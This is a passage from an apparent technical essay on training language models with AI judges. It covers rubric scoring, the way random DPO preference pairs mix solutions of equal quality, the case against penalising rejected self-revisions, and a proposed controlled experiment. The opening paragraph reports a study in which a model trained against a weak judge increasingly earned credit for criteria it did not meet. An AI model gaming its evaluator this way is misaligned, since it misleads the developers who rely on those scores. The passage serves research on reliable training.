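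None of this shows how often the scores were wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of medical answers in which a weak judge checked responses against a list of criteria. Of the criteria the judge newly credited, the share that the responses did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Even with the strong judge, other judges that did not use the list preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% of the questions. Better judging does not help if the criteria miss what makes an answer good.

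### Pairs chosen by an AI judge

Developers often turn a judge's marks into preference pairs for DPO. With the judge from the earlier example, they could pair an accepted solution with a rejected one at random.

| What the pair really contains | Solve rate 0.3 | Solve rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Good preferred to bad | 62.5% | 63.2% |
| Bad preferred to bad | 32.4% | 3.5% |
| Good preferred to good | 3.3% | 31.6% |
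| Bad preferred to good | 1.7% | 1.8% |

Pairs that rank the worse solution above the better one are rare at both solve rates. The main problem is that about a third of the pairs contain two solutions of the same quality. Early in training, these pairs mostly teach the model to prefer one bad solution to another, and later they train it to avoid good solutions. They add noise if the judge's errors are random, but if the judge is biased toward a certain length or style, they teach the model that bias, because the solutions don't differ in quality.

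A judge that compares responses directly has the same problem. Two responses sampled from a capable model may be equally good, but the judge must still pick one, and DPO then treats the other as a failure.

Testing whether the rejected responses in DPO help requires a control that fine-tunes the same starting model on only the same preferred responses. Comparing DPO with the untrained model isn't enough, because DPO might improve the model only by training on the preferred responses. Of the experiments above, the positives-only runs by Zeng and colleagues are closest to this control, but they used group averages instead of pairs and gave the judge a reference answer. Their mixed results give no strong reason to expect that penalizing rejected responses will help when the judge has no reference answer.

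### Revisions that the judge turned down

Some training methods ask a model to write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it. A judge then accepts or rejects the revision. Accepted revisions can serve as positive training examples, and rejected ones as negatives. No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether penalising rejected revisions works better than discarding them, so the argument for penalising them has to rely on evidence from related settings.

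A rejected revision may still be better than its draft. Suppose the judge gives the draft 4 out of 10 and the revision 6, and accepts only scores of 7 or more. Training penalises the revision as a failure, even though the criticism improved the solution. This may make the improvements less likely along with the remaining faults, and the lost probability may go back to responses like the draft, which the model already favoured. Scoring the revision by its improvement over the draft would give +2 instead. This is similar to valuing a step by how much it changes the chance of success, and both need accurate values before and after the change.

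Rejected revisions are also more likely to be good than rejected drafts, if revising improves responses. If it raises the share of good responses from 30% to 60%, the illustrative judge would reject 6 good revisions and 32 bad ones out of 100, so 16% of the rejected revisions would be good, compared with 5% of the rejected drafts. If bad revisions are also more polished than bad drafts, the judge will accept more of them, and the share of rejected revisions that are good will rise further.

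The most serious problem is that the model, the critic and the judge may make the same mistakes, especially when all three are the same model or closely related. Suppose the critic and the judge each miss 20% of factual errors. If their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 20% do. Shared mistakes can also make a judge wrongly reject good revisions. A judge that has learned a common misconception can reject a revision that corrects it, and penalising that revision makes the model less likely to produce the correction. Adding judges may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

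The model writes a revision after reading its draft and the criticism. If training penalises the revision as a direct answer to the original question, it penalises text that the model might almost never write when given only the question. The revision is then an off-policy negative and needs the same safeguards as other stale failures.

A direct test would use mathematics or programming problems with known answers but keep the answers out of training. The model would write drafts, criticisms and revisions, and a judge without the answers would mark the revisions. Every version would imitate the same accepted revisions with the same weight. One version would discard the rejected revisions, another would penalise them all, and a third would penalise only those that the judge scored below their drafts. A fourth would apply the same total penalty to revisions chosen at random, to check whether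 the judge's choice matters or any penalty would help, for instance by keeping entropy high. A fifth would penalise the revisions that a verifier with the withheld answers marks wrong, to show how much a perfect judge could add.

The researchers should repeat the comparison with one judge from the same family as the trained model and one from another family. A difference in the results would suggest that the related judge makes some of the same mistakes as the model. They should sample new revisions as the model improves and use the hidden verifier to track how many of the rejected ones are right. At the end, they should measure pass@1, pass@k and how often a revision improves on its draft. If penalties raised accuracy but made revising less useful, the model would have learned to write better first drafts but lost some of its ability to correct them. A second round on open-ended questions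 would need people to compare the responses without knowing which training method produced them, since a related judge could share the errors under study.
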